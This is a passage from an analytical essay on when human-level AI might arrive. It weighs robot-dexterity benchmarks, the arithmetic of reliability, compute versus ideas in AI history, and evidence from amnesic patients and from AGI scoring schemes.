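Videos since then have made robots look far more capable than this, so it matters whether a person was controlling them. At a Tesla event in October 2024, humanoids served drinks and chatted with guests while people operated them remotely. When the company 1X offered a household humanoid for sale a year later, a Wall Street Journal reporter watched it take five minutes to put three items into a dishwasher, with a person in a headset controlling it throughout. Such demonstrations prove that the motors and joints are good enough for the job, but not that software can do it alone.

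Tests with counted attempts are more informative. Two American start-ups, Physical Intelligence and Generalist, have published success rates for robots working alone, and Stanford researchers ran a contest, the BEHAVIOR Challenge.

| Test | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| BEHAVIOR Challenge winner, late 2025 | 50 long household chores, in simulation | 26%, with credit for partly finished chores |
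| Physical Intelligence, November 2025 | Making espresso, folding laundry, assembling boxes, after practice on those tasks | Above 90% on most |
| Physical Intelligence, December 2025 | Chores that an outside roboticist had proposed, such as washing a greasy pan, after training on each | About half |
| Generalist, April 2026 | Simple repeated jobs such as folding boxes, with about an hour of robot data for each | 99% on average |

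The companies chose how to test their own systems, and nobody has independently repeated the 99% result. Even if the results in the table are accurate, they depend heavily on how narrow the job is. A robot that scores 99% at folding the same box all day is useful to a warehouse. The long chores are closer to what a capable adult does at home, and the best score on them was 26%.

Forecasts for robot hands have mostly been too early or can't be judged yet. Musk expected several thousand of Tesla's humanoids to be doing useful work by the end of 2025, but in January 2026 he conceded that Tesla's factories weren't using them in any material way. Brooks predicted in 2018 that dexterous robot hands would become generally available no earlier than 2030, and hoped for 2040.

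### Does dexterity need touch data?

Brooks gave his reasons for expecting slow progress in a September 2025 essay on humanoid robots. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors of several kinds, with around 1,000 in each fingertip. He described an experiment in which a person took about seven seconds to pick up a match and light it, and about four times as long after researchers numbed her fingertips. She could still see what she was doing, so sight was a poor substitute for touch.

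Brooks therefore argued that if dexterity depends on touch, no amount of video will give robots the information they need to learn it. Deep learning succeeded with images, speech and text partly because people had spent decades recording them in formats that preserve the important information. No comparable store of touch data exists. Companies that film people doing housework capture where the hands go, but not how hard they press or whether a glass has begun to slip.

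Several results count against the strong form of this claim. In 2023 researchers at Stanford and elsewhere built a cheap two-armed robot called ALOHA, with cameras but no touch sensors. After about ten minutes of human demonstrations per task, it could do fiddly jobs such as slotting a battery into a remote control, with success rates of 80 to 90%. Human surgeons also operated through the da Vinci robot for two decades with almost no sense of force, and learned to judge from the screen how hard they were pulling on a thread. Many delicate tasks evidently don't require touch, as long as the camera has a clear view.

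Touch is harder to do without when the hand blocks the view, as when someone feels for keys at the bottom of a bag. Amazon added force sensing to Vulcan, a warehouse robot it announced in 2025, because the robot has to push items into crowded fabric bins. Amazon said Vulcan could handle about three-quarters of the items in stock. Vulcan supports Brooks's view that touch matters, but it also undermines his point about data, because a fleet of such robots records touch data as it works. The shortage of recordings he described is real and may last years, but companies can make more if they are willing to pay for the sensors.

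### From 99% to 99.99%

In both driving and handling objects, the first success came long before reliable performance. A vehicle drove itself on an autobahn in 1987, and 39 years later the leading American company had taken its cars off the freeways because of roadworks. The gap is easier to understand if we count failures instead of successes, since a 99% success rate still means one failure in every 100 attempts.

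Suppose a household robot does 200 small jobs a day, such as lifting a glass or closing a drawer. At 99% reliability it fails twice a day. At 99.99% it fails once every 50 days. The success rate has risen by less than one percentage point, but failures have fallen a hundredfold:

(1 − 0.99) ÷ (1 − 0.9999) = 0.01 ÷ 0.0001 = 100

The difference grows with longer tasks. If making dinner takes 50 steps and any failure spoils it, a robot that is 99% reliable at each step succeeds 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 61% of the time. At 99.99% per step, it succeeds 99.5% of the time. Robots that detect their mistakes and try again do better, which is one reason to test whole chores as well as single movements.

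Going from 99% to 99.99% reliability means cutting the failure rate a hundredfold, which takes between six and seven halvings. If engineers halve the rate every year, they need almost seven years, and if each halving takes two years, they need more than thirteen. Waymo's public service in Phoenix also came thirteen years after the 2007 race, but that is only one case, and nobody measured the failure rate steadily over that period.

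Testing gets harder as well. To be 95% confident that a robot fails less than once in 100 attempts, its makers need about 300 attempts in a row without a failure. For less than once in 10,000, they need about 30,000. Each attempt at a physical task takes time, and someone has to clean up after failures. Simulators help, but only with situations their designers thought to include. They miss cases like a police officer being hidden from view partway through directing traffic.

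Software that works only with text or code can run 30,000 tests overnight and undo most of its errors. If the subsystem AI now lacks also works only with text or code, it could take much less time to go from first success to dependable use than cars did.

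## Did these tasks wait for ideas or for computing power?

The case for a long delay depends on each hard capacity being a separate problem, so that solving the others does not help solve the last one. The tasks that machines have already mastered, or partly mastered, can test this assumption. The table gives an early deadline for each task and the year someone met a fairly strict standard.

| Task | Early deadline | Year met | Standard |
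|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 1959 | 2018, disputed | Professional level on separate news sentences |
| Vision | 1966 | 2015 | One practised person's error on ImageNet |
| Chess | 1967 | 1997 | Beating the world champion |
| Speech | 1976 | 2017 | Careful transcriber's level on strangers' phone calls |
| Driving | 2017 | 2020 | Public rides in one city with nobody at the wheel |
| Humanoid robots | 2025 | Not met by January 2026 | Several thousand doing useful work |

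Deep learning succeeded at translation, vision and speech within a span of about three years, which suggests that the same obstacle had held back all three. Computers mastered chess much earlier using a different method, and useful humanoid robots don't exist yet.

Whether the missing capacities share an obstacle makes a large difference to the odds. Suppose five are missing today and each has a 10% chance of taking another fifty years. If they are independent, the chance that at least one takes that long is

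1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

If all five depend on the same thing, the chance of a delay is only 10%, and all five would be late together. Compute is the obvious candidate for a shared obstacle, because every program needs it. Ideas are more likely to be specific to one task, although deep learning worked for several.

### Moravec's paradox

Moravec's paradox is named after Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he wrote that it was fairly easy to make computers play checkers at an adult's level but "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement.

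In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) recalls the shock of the early 1970s, when researchers at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and robot arms to their computers. Their reasoning programs did about as well as first-year university students, but the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed completely.

His explanation was evolution. Our ancestors' survival depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and large parts of the brain became very good at both. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, so people do it badly and find it hard. A machine that catches a ball has to match abilities that evolved over all that time, while a machine that plays chess is competing with a brain that evolved for other things.

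Age alone doesn't explain the pattern. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, points out that animals have communicated for a very long time, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. He adds a second condition, that being better at the skill must have given an animal a large advantage. When natural selection has strongly favored a skill, people differ little in it and so think of it as easy. Erdil therefore expected machines to take over parts of mathematics, research and software engineering, where the best people far outdo the median, before plumbing or surgery. Progress so far has roughly followed that order.

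Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, thinks Moravec's paradox mostly reflects what researchers choose to work on. In AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, he notes that nobody has tested it on a fair sample of tasks. Thousands of tasks are easy for both people and machines, such as judging how bright a picture is, and programmers automate them without comment. Others are hard for both, such as predicting hit songs, and few serious researchers try them. If we ignore both groups, we are left with only the tasks on which people and machines differ, so the paradox seems to hold.

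Narayanan is right that the paradox isn't a law. Vision was a standard example of it until deep learning arrived, and he warns that robotics could change just as suddenly. But human-level AI has to do what every capable adult can do, and the evolutionary explanation still gives some guidance about which of those abilities are harder to build. It gives a mild reason to doubt that memory will be solved soon. Animals have learned from experience for hundreds of millions of years, and an animal that couldn't would soon starve, so lasting learning meets both of Erdil's conditions, as sight and movement do.

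### How Moravec got his dates

Moravec thought that seeing and moving were late mainly because they needed more calculation than anyone could afford. To find out how much, he started with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. It detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take

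1,000,000 × 100 × 10 = 1 billion instructions per second

Moravec then scaled his retina estimate up to the whole brain. In 1988 he used neuron counts and got 10 trillion operations per second. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) used volume instead. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gave 100 trillion.

| Estimate made in | Operations per second | When the hardware would arrive |
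|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1 trillion | In about ten years, given a project on the scale of Apollo |
| 1988 | 10 trillion | Before 2010 in a $10 million supercomputer, by 2030 in a $1,000 computer |
| 1998 | 100 trillion | Before 2030 in home computers |

Moravec's dates of 2010 and, later, the 2020s were for hardware, although people sometimes say he predicted human-level AI for 2010 and then moved the date. He usually allowed longer for the machines themselves. In 1991 he expected robots that could reason, with most human abilities, between 2030 and 2040. In 1998 he expected machines to match the last human skills, including hand-eye coordination and social interaction, within another half-century. He did once give 2010 as the date for "truly smart machines", in an essay on settling space, but he got it from a loose analogy with the pace of evolution. His failed prediction came earlier, in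 the 1970s, when his essay *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* offered a route to human equivalence "perhaps by the next decade".

Moravec's later hardware dates have held up well. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he reports that Virginia Tech had connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured more than 10 trillion operations per second. By 2025, a gaming graphics card with a list price of about $2,000 could do 100 trillion.

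The estimate of the brain is much less certain, but errors in it have a limited effect on the dates. Anders Sandberg, who commented on the 1998 article, doubted that the retina was typical of the brain, and his own rough count was 100 times higher. Moravec thought computing power was doubling every year. At that rate, a hundredfold error moves the date by log₂(100) ≈ 6.6 years.

### The evidence for compute

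According to Moravec, AI programs ran at about a million instructions per second (1 MIPS) in 1960 and at about the same speed in 1990, while computers in general became 100,000 times more powerful. AI laboratories had little money, so as prices fell they bought cheaper machines rather than faster ones. After 1990 the power available to each program doubled every year, and programs were soon reading print, transcribing speech and steering vehicles across the country.

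Chess programmers were an exception, because computer manufacturers lent them their best machines. Moravec writes that over forty years, chess programs needed a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences they could examine, but only a handful of good ideas. Deep Blue was checking 200 million positions a second when it beat Garry Kasparov in 1997.

Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, objected that Moravec's examples (chess, speech and image analysis) came from the fields that many AI researchers had avoided because they seemed to need too much computing. Those researchers had chosen problems that seemed to depend on how much a program knew, where faster machines might not help. Moravec conceded that other bottlenecks would matter if a few researchers suddenly received enormous machines, but he insisted that for now computing power was "the pacing factor for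 AI".

The best evidence for Moravec's view has since come from computer vision. AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet contest by a wide margin, was a convolutional network, meaning that it applied the same small sets of weights to every part of a picture. Its makers trained it by backpropagation, which calculates how much each weight contributed to an error and adjusts that weight accordingly. Both methods dated from the 1980s. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs used them to read handwritten digits from American postcodes. They trained their network for three days on a workstation, using about 7,300 pictures, each 16 pixels square. It took another 23 years for the same approach to work on large colour photographs.

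The arithmetic shows why. Dive into Deep Learning's *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations*, a textbook chapter, estimates that labelling one picture took AlexNet about a billion steps of one multiplication and one addition each. Learning from the picture cost three times as much as labelling it, and the network went through 1.2 million pictures 90 times:

10⁹ × 2 × 3 × 1,200,000 × 90 ≈ 6.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

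Dividing the number of operations a task requires by an earlier machine's speed gives the time that machine would have needed. These times are rough, since an instruction isn't quite the same as a floating-point operation.

| Machine | Operations per second | Time to train AlexNet |
|---|---|---|
| Typical AI workstation until 1990 | 1 million | 21,000 years |
| Expensive workstation, mid-1990s | 100 million | 210 years |
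| Cray 2 supercomputer, 1980s | 1 billion | 21 years |
| Two gaming graphics cards, 2012 | 1.4 trillion in practice | 5 to 6 days |

The AI writer Jacob Cannell uses a lower estimate of 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, which would shorten the mid-1990s figure to about 160 years. By either estimate, nobody could have run the experiment in 1990.

In 2022 Cannell extended the comparison to brains. He multiplied each brain's estimated operations per second by the time it spends learning, and compared the result with the training compute of artificial networks. CLIP, an image-recognition network from OpenAI, took about 10²¹ operations to train, roughly the same as his figure for a monkey's visual cortex. Chinchilla, a large language model, took 6 × 10²³, close to the 10²⁴ he gave the language areas of a human brain. His figure for a whole human brain was 10²⁵. Cannell concluded that ability depends mostly on training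 compute, and gave a 75% chance of AGI by 2032.

Cannell's list does rank strong systems above weak ones, but he chose the examples, and the brain figures could be wrong by a factor of ten or more. The list also includes the network that secures the Ethereum cryptocurrency, at 5 × 10²⁸, which has learned nothing. His rule applies only to networks with an efficient design and suitable data, so somebody has to find the design and collect the data first.

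### The evidence for ideas and data

Compute on AlexNet's scale existed before 2012. Epoch AI lists two language models from 2007 with training runs of 7.7 × 10¹⁷ and 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, spread over 400 and 1,500 processors. A well-funded company could therefore have trained something like AlexNet five years early if it had known what to train and had the training images, but Fei-Fei Li's team didn't publish ImageNet until 2009. A lack of compute explains most of the wait between 1989 and 2007, but not the five years after that.

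Training a deep network also takes tricks that look obvious afterwards. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, describe several in *“Obvious” Insights Take Time*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. One is to shrink the random numbers that a network starts with, so that the values passing through its layers don't grow out of control. Researchers found this trick about sixty years after neural networks were first proposed in 1943. Another is to replace negative numbers with zero between layers, instead of squeezing every number through a smooth curve, which often leaves almost no signal to learn from.

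Slow computers probably caused part of these decades of delay. Kunihiko Fukushima had already replaced negative numbers with zero in a vision network in 1969. But discovering that this works better than the smooth curve in deep networks required training them both ways and comparing the results. For most of those decades, a single training run on a realistic problem would have taken longer than a researcher's lifetime.

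The transformer is a stronger example of an idea that mattered. Earlier language networks read a passage one word at a time. In 2017 researchers at Google published a design that processes all the words at once and learns which ones are relevant to which, and nearly all large language models now use it or something close to it. Even for these models, hardware wasn't strictly the limit. According to The Decoder, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Distributed Training Interactive Simulator* found that AlexNet's graphics cards could have supported a training run on the scale of GPT-4, which needed between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP, with an unlimited budget. At the speed AlexNet's cards achieved, the lower figure would take roughly 460,000 cards running for a year. Nobody in 2012 had a reason to spend that much, because nobody knew what such a run would produce.

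Robotics is the best evidence that computing power isn't the whole explanation. In 1991 Moravec forecast that between 2000 and 2010 robots would climb stairs, handle most objects, clean bathrooms and cook meals from fresh ingredients. He thought a billion operations per second would be enough. By his later figures, research robots had half of that in 1998 and the amount was doubling every year, so they had enough computing power by about 1999. More than 25 years later, the best score on the BEHAVIOR Challenge's long household chores was 26%. Cannell blames the lag in robotics partly on the difficulty of making capable, affordable bodies, but the demonstrations with remotely operated robots suggest that software and training data, including recordings of touch, are a larger part of the problem.

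Comparisons with the brain now support the same conclusion. Erdil estimates that the brain performs 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. A person has lived about a billion seconds by age 30, so their brain has used 10²³ to 10²⁵ FLOP by then. Training GPT-4 took at least that much, and later systems that probably used more still count blocks far worse than adults do. AI systems also train on far more data than a person ever receives. Erdil infers that the brain must have better algorithms for at least some tasks.

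### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky argued in 2021 that nobody can use the brain's computing power to predict when AI will arrive. In an imaginary conversation with Moravec, he separates three things that determine the date: how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power a given level of knowledge requires. We can extrapolate the first from a graph, but we know very little about the other two, and ignorance of either is enough to make the forecast unreliable.

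In his view, the brain doesn't fix the amount of computing that human-level AI requires, because it didn't evolve to be efficient in the way an engineer would design it to be. A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, so the brain has to do a huge number of things in parallel, while a chip can do billions of steps a second, one after another. Building a mind could take less computing than a brain uses, or might take vastly more, depending on how well the builder understands minds.

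Yudkowsky unfairly portrays Moravec as expecting strong AI in about 2010. The objection to Moravec still holds, because hardware arrived on his schedule but household robots didn't. It also applies to confident forecasts of a long delay. If nobody knows how much computing power a missing subsystem needs at a given level of knowledge, nobody can be confident that building it will take until 2076.

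A defender of Moravec can reply that compute often determines when an idea starts to work. Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT published evidence for this in 2025. Earlier research had estimated that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's team removed the main innovations from small models one at a time and could account for a factor of less than 10. Including other innovations from the literature raised the total to less than 100. Most of the improvement they could explain came from the switch to transformers, whose advantage over older networks grows with the amount of compute.

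If that is right, someone who had invented the transformer in 1995 would have tried it on a small problem, found a modest improvement and probably moved on. It would also mean that there is no fixed answer to how much of AI's progress came from compute and how much from ideas, because the value of the idea depended on the compute, just as the area gained by lengthening a field depends on its width.

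The time between an idea and its first success has been longer when the task needed more computing power than was available. Backpropagation became popular in 1986. Networks trained with it could read digits within three years, but took 26 years to win a contest at recognizing photographs, which needed far more computing power. The transformer was introduced when computing power was plentiful. It beat earlier translation systems in the paper that introduced it, and OpenAI used it for GPT-3 three years later.

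### What this means for the next subsystem

A subsystem becomes available when the last of its own ingredients does:

T(subsystem) = max(T(idea), T(data), T(compute))

If the missing subsystem is held up by a lack of compute, its main idea has probably already been published, and other gaps should close at about the same time. If it lacks data, someone can pay to collect the data, as Li's team did for ImageNet. If it lacks an idea, progress on everything else may do little to speed it up.

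A gap such as lasting memory now seems more likely to require a new idea than vision did. In 1990, a vision researcher's workstation would have needed 21,000 years to complete a training run that later worked. Today's largest training runs match or exceed estimates of the computation a human brain uses to learn everything it knows. It is therefore more plausible now than in 1990 that the last subsystem could stay missing despite progress elsewhere. The breakthroughs of 2012 to 2018 came largely from giving old ideas enough computing power and data, and that may not work again.

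But the same fact makes a fifty-year wait less likely. Vision took so long partly because, for most of the period, researchers couldn't find out whether their ideas worked. In 1990 they couldn't have bought enough computing power for a fair test at any price. A single modern data-centre chip, which Erdil rates as similar to a human brain in raw processing power, could repeat AlexNet's training in about an hour, even running at a fifth of its full speed. A researcher with a new idea about memory can now test it on a small model within days. If the idea helps only in very large models, as was mostly true of the transformer, a fair test might cost millions of dollars, and a good idea could still go unnoticed for some years.

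## Can an intelligence lack one subsystem and still be general?

The case for a long delay depends on the premise that human-level AI needs every one of a set of subsystems. People who lack part of the brain or one of the senses provide a rough test of that premise. If they can think and work as well as other adults, the missing part isn't essential to general intelligence, even if it is useful.

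### A man who couldn't form new memories

H.M., an American man, had suffered seizures since the age of ten. In September 1953, when H.M. was 27, the surgeon William Scoville tried to control them by removing tissue from the inner side of both temporal lobes. This tissue included much of the hippocampus, which the brain uses to form lasting memories of facts and events. The seizures became less disabling, but H.M. could no longer recognise the hospital staff or find his way to the bathroom.

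*Loss of Recent Memory After Bilateral Hippocampal Lesions* (Scoville and Milner, 1957) reports that the patient H.M. had an IQ of 112 in 1955, up from 104 before his operation, possibly because he was less drowsy. Scoville and Milner found nothing wrong with his perception, abstract thinking or reasoning. But his memory quotient, which also averages about 100, was 67. He thought it was still March 1953, and he did not remember the doctor he had been talking to just before the test.

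Ten months after his family moved a few blocks along the same street, he still didn't know the new address and couldn't be trusted to find his way home alone. His mother had to tell him where the lawn mower was, even if he had used it the day before. Half an hour after eating lunch in front of Milner, he couldn't remember eating at all. A casual observer would have taken him for a fairly normal man, but he never lived independently.

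An IQ test takes an hour or two and puts everything the person needs on the table, so it can't detect this kind of loss. Most of the exams that AI companies use to advertise their models can't detect it either.

H.M. kept some kinds of lasting learning. Over three days he got steadily better at tracing a star while watching his hand in a mirror, though he couldn't remember practicing. He also drew an accurate floor plan of a house he moved into five years after the operation. Some of this learning may have depended on tissue that Scoville left behind. According to *Compensating for Language Deficits in Amnesia I*, roughly the rear half of the main body of the hippocampus survived, although nobody established whether it worked.

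### Children with early damage

H.M. had 27 years of ordinary learning behind him when he lost his memory. In 1997 Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and colleagues described three young people whose hippocampi had been damaged much earlier in life, one at birth and the others at ages four and nine. The review *Semantic Memory and the Hippocampus* puts their hippocampi at 43% to 61% of normal size. The three couldn't reliably remember events in their lives, yet they grew up with normal intelligence, literacy and general knowledge.

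Later patients fit the same pattern. *Semantic memory in developmental amnesia* (Elward and Vargha-Khadem, 2018) describes 18 patients with an average IQ of 95 and an average memory quotient of 61. One patient, Jon, regularly took the underground to the researchers' laboratory. One day the station lift was out of order and he had to climb 171 steps. When he arrived, he confidently told the researchers that he had taken the lift, because he always did.

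Jon knew what he usually did without remembering any of the occasions. He seems to have learned such facts slowly, by repetition. In one experiment, healthy volunteers needed three rounds of teaching to recall a set of new facts reliably, while Jon could recall only half of them after six. Twelve weeks later, the volunteers had forgotten much of what they had learned. Jon remembered 33% of the facts from his second session and the volunteers remembered 41%, a difference that could be due to chance.

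People whose hippocampi are damaged in adulthood do worse at learning new facts than those damaged early in life, probably because a young brain can reorganise itself. *Impaired spatial and non-spatial configural learning in patients with hippocampal pathology* describes a man who was studying for a PhD when an illness damaged both his hippocampi. His verbal IQ was still 116, but he had to give up the degree.

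Even the children's recovery has limits. According to *Using recognition testing to support semantic learning in developmental amnesia*, they can't become as independent as others their age and depend heavily on family and teachers. Some still manage a good deal. H.C., a participant in *Imagining Other People's Experiences in a Person with Impaired Episodic Memory*, finished an ordinary high school and a year of technical college. She left a later cookery course after a year, and at 23 she was engaged to be married.

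### Living without a cerebellum or without sight

The cerebellum contains most of the brain's neurons and helps to coordinate movement. A very few people have none. In 2014 doctors in China described a 24-year-old woman without a cerebellum who had learned to speak clearly at six and to walk unaided at seven. Her gait was unsteady and she had a mild intellectual impairment, but she was married with a daughter.

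A girl described in *Cerebellar Agenesis and Bilateral Polimicrogyria Associated with Rare Variants* began walking at three. Her language developed late, and at five she still had poor balance and slurred speech. Her cerebral cortex had also formed abnormally, so doctors can't attribute all of these problems to the missing cerebellum. Still, the two cases suggest that the rest of the brain can take over much of what the cerebellum does, though slowly and imperfectly.

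Blind people come much closer to a full range of adult abilities. Nicholas Saunderson lost his sight to smallpox at about age one, and in 1711 he became Lucasian Professor of Mathematics at Cambridge, a post that Isaac Newton had held. Blind adults can't drive or do work that depends on sight, but many live alone and have professional careers.

Blind children do better than sighted children on some tests and worse on others. In *Does Blindness Boost Working Memory?*, a comparison of 249 children in South Africa and Austria, blind children averaged 118.6 for working memory and sighted children 104.8. In verbal comprehension, the blind children averaged 83.0 and the sighted children 95.5. Blindness doesn't always bring a verbal deficit, though. The 21 blind and partially sighted Italian children in *Early visual deprivation disrupts the mental representation of numbers* averaged 108. Children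 blind from birth can lag in development by up to two years, according to *To see or not to see*, but as adults they generally do as well as sighted people, even on spatial tasks. They tend to use words or remembered movements where sighted people use mental pictures, according to *Adults' spatial scaling of tactile maps*.

### What the patients still had

All these people had lost an organ or a source of information, but none had lost every way of learning. A blind child can still learn from sound and touch. Jon could learn facts by repetition, and even H.M. could improve at mirror drawing.

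A language model with frozen weights lacks even the slow route to lasting learning that H.M. had. Like him, it has a large store of older knowledge, which it acquired in training. Amnesic patients like him therefore can't show us how far a mind could get if it had never had a method of lasting learning. Their disabilities may also overstate the problem for machines, since engineers, unlike surgeons, can design a system around a gap from the start.

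With those limits, the cases suggest that the first premise is true of some subsystems and false of others. Sight isn't necessary for first-rate intellectual work, but lasting memory seems to be necessary for much of it, since the PhD student couldn't finish his degree despite reasoning ability well above average. If AGI has to match a capable adult on every cognitive task, the premise becomes true almost by definition, because any subsystem worth naming is needed for some task. But Saunderson would fail that standard too, because he couldn't have described a photograph.

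### A few learning methods or many mechanisms?

How much one missing subsystem matters also depends on how many different parts a mind has. In 1978 the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that the neocortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, performs the same basic operation everywhere. In his view, the areas for sight and hearing have similar circuits and do different jobs because they receive input from different nerves.

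Some evidence supports him. In people who have been blind since early childhood, the visual cortex becomes active when they read Braille, and they make more mistakes if researchers disrupt that region with magnetic pulses. Researchers at MIT rerouted nerve fibres from the eyes of newborn ferrets into the pathway for hearing. The ferrets' auditory cortex developed cells that responded to lines at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex do.

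Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, extends the idea to most of the brain in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems* (last revised in January 2026). He estimates that more than 90% of the brain by volume "learns from scratch", meaning its outputs are useless at first and improve with experience. This learning subsystem includes the cortex, hippocampus and cerebellum. The rest, mainly the brainstem and hypothalamus, is a steering subsystem with built-in reactions and drives. It sends rewards to the learning subsystem, so a squirrel learns to bury nuts and a person learns to seek status.

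Byrnes thinks that general intelligence needs only a few of these drives, perhaps curiosity and a tendency to pay attention to people and speech, and maybe only early in training. He does not include social instincts such as guilt and sympathy, because high-functioning sociopaths seem to lack some of these and still understand the world well. He thinks it plausible that researchers will understand the learning subsystem well enough to build AGI within a decade or two, though he says it could take longer.

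In *The Atoms of Neural Computation* (2014), Gary Marcus, Adam Marblestone and Thomas Dean doubted that one standard circuit could explain the cortex. They suggested that the cortex combines many kinds of elementary computation, arranged differently for different jobs. If they are right, a successful theory of vision might contribute little to a theory of language or planning.

If the brain relies on a few general learning methods, a missing ability in a machine could have either of two causes. The developers may not have given the machine suitable data or sensors, which is fairly easy to fix. Or the machine may lack one of the learning methods, which would be much more serious and should weaken many abilities at once. For instance, a system that can't retain anything should also be bad at long projects, getting to know a client and becoming an expert in a new field.

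If the brain has many specialised mechanisms, losing one should usually do less damage, but there are more of them to discover. Suppose each mechanism that researchers still need has a 5% chance of taking fifty years, independently of the others. With three to find, the chance of at least one such delay is

1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%

and with thirty it is

1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 79%

The second figure is probably far too high, even if Marcus and his colleagues are right about the brain. It rests on the assumption that people must discover each mechanism separately, but training can produce specialised mechanisms that nobody designed. AlexNet's first layer learned to detect edges at various angles, much as the visual cortex does. Transformers now handle text, images and sound with fairly small changes.

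For perception and language, the evidence from AI favours a few general methods. H.M.'s case counts against the strictest version of Mountcastle's idea, because his intact cortex couldn't do the hippocampus's job. It fits Byrnes's version better, since that version allows for several learning methods. On that view, memory that forms quickly and lasts could be one of the few capacities whose absence would be serious.

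### Scoring a mind in ten parts

The definition of AGI that Hendrycks and colleagues published in October 2025 divides a mind into ten domains. They took most of the structure from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities. Psychologists built that classification from more than a century of test results, using a statistical method called factor analysis to find groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well.

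Each domain counts for 10% of the score, and 100% means AGI. Evaluators test systems on the kinds of tasks psychologists set for people, such as recalling a story after a delay or finding a path through a maze. Motor skill doesn't count, but speed with a computer mouse does. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%. GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 57%, with full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, and zero for storing long-term memories. Newer models may well score higher.

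Factor analysis finds the ways people differ, so it can easily miss an ability that nearly everyone has to about the same degree. For example, almost every adult can remember this morning, so a theory built on differences between healthy people may not reveal how much else depends on that memory.

Brett Reynolds objects to the equal weights. A slow system can still learn and reason, Reynolds (2025) argues in *From Checklists to Clusters*, whereas one that can't retain anything can't build on experience. He would give more weight to the abilities that are most central to intelligence:

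weight = λ × g + (1 − λ) × s

Here g measures how closely an ability correlates with general intelligence in people, and s is a judgement about how much else depends on that ability. Each adds up to 100% across the domains. Reynolds sets λ between 0.6 and 0.9, so the human data count for more than the judgement. The table compares the two models' scores in each domain with illustrative weights that he offers as a starting point.

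| Domain | GPT-4, out of 10 | GPT-5, out of 10 | Reynolds's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | 13% |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | 12% |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | 13% |
| Reasoning on new problems | 0 | 7 | 14% |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | 12% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 | 7% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 | 7% |
| Vision | 0 | 4 | 8% |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 | 8% |
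| Speed | 3 | 3 | 6% |

Reynolds's weights worsen the problem he complains about. They reduce memory storage from 10% of the total score to 7%, so a system with total amnesia could score 93%. GPT-5's total rises from 57% to about 64% because it did best in the domains that gain weight. Reynolds is right that the domains aren't equally important, but correlations among people whose memory works are a poor guide to what happens when memory is missing.

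His other, more useful proposal is to teach a system something, wait, and test it again in a new session without giving it the earlier text. Testing H.M. twice in this way would have revealed his amnesia immediately.

### Average or weakest part?

Suppose a system gets full marks in nine domains and zero in the tenth. Its average is

(9 × 100% + 0%) ÷ 10 = 90%

but if its score is that of its weakest part, it gets zero. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise the problem. They warn that a system with 90% overall and no memory storage would be severely limited, and they recommend reporting all ten scores.

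The geometric mean is a compromise. For ten domains, it is the tenth root of the product of their scores. The table shows what happens as the tenth domain improves and the other nine stay at 100%.

| Score in the tenth domain | Average | Geometric mean | Weakest part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 91% | 79% | 10% |
| 50% | 95% | 93% | 50% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Under the geometric mean, the total score depends almost entirely on whether the weak domain is at exactly zero. A trivial improvement there, from 0% to 10%, can raise the total from 0% to 79%. The geometric mean is therefore a bad way to judge how close a system is to AGI.

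It makes more sense to ask what share of tasks needs the missing subsystem than to score intelligence by a fixed rule. If that share is q, the system can do at most 1 − q of the tasks, however good its other parts are. For vision, q is small in mathematics and large in surgery. For lasting memory, q is large in almost any job that takes months to learn. No fixed rule deals well with both Saunderson and H.M. Scoring by the weakest part gives Saunderson zero because he couldn't see, while averaging the parts lowers H.M.'s score by only about ten points out of 100 for an injury that left him dependent on others for life.

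### Human thinking without human senses

Peter Voss, who helped coin the term AGI in 2002, doesn't think an AGI needs every human ability. *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (Voss and Jovanović, 2023) proposes a "Helen-Hawking model", named after Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, and Stephen Hawking, who was almost completely paralysed. An AGI of this kind would think as well as a person but wouldn't need human-level senses or dexterity. It would still need some contact with the world, perhaps through a screen, keyboard and mouse.

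This standard would remove several of the hardest subsystems from the list. An AGI would not need to be able to handle a greasy pan or drive, so Brooks's argument that AGI has to wait for self-driving cars would fail. The standard is also fair for intellectual work, since Hawking was paralyzed and nobody doubts that he was intelligent.

Keller and Hawking are weaker precedents for a machine with poor senses than they appear. Keller could see and hear until she was 19 months old, and she later learned language through touch, from a teacher who spelled words into her hand. Hawking was 21 when doctors diagnosed his illness, so he had spent two decades moving around and handling things. Both relied on other people for physical help. A machine that works through a screen needs decent vision, unless its developers connect it directly to the software.

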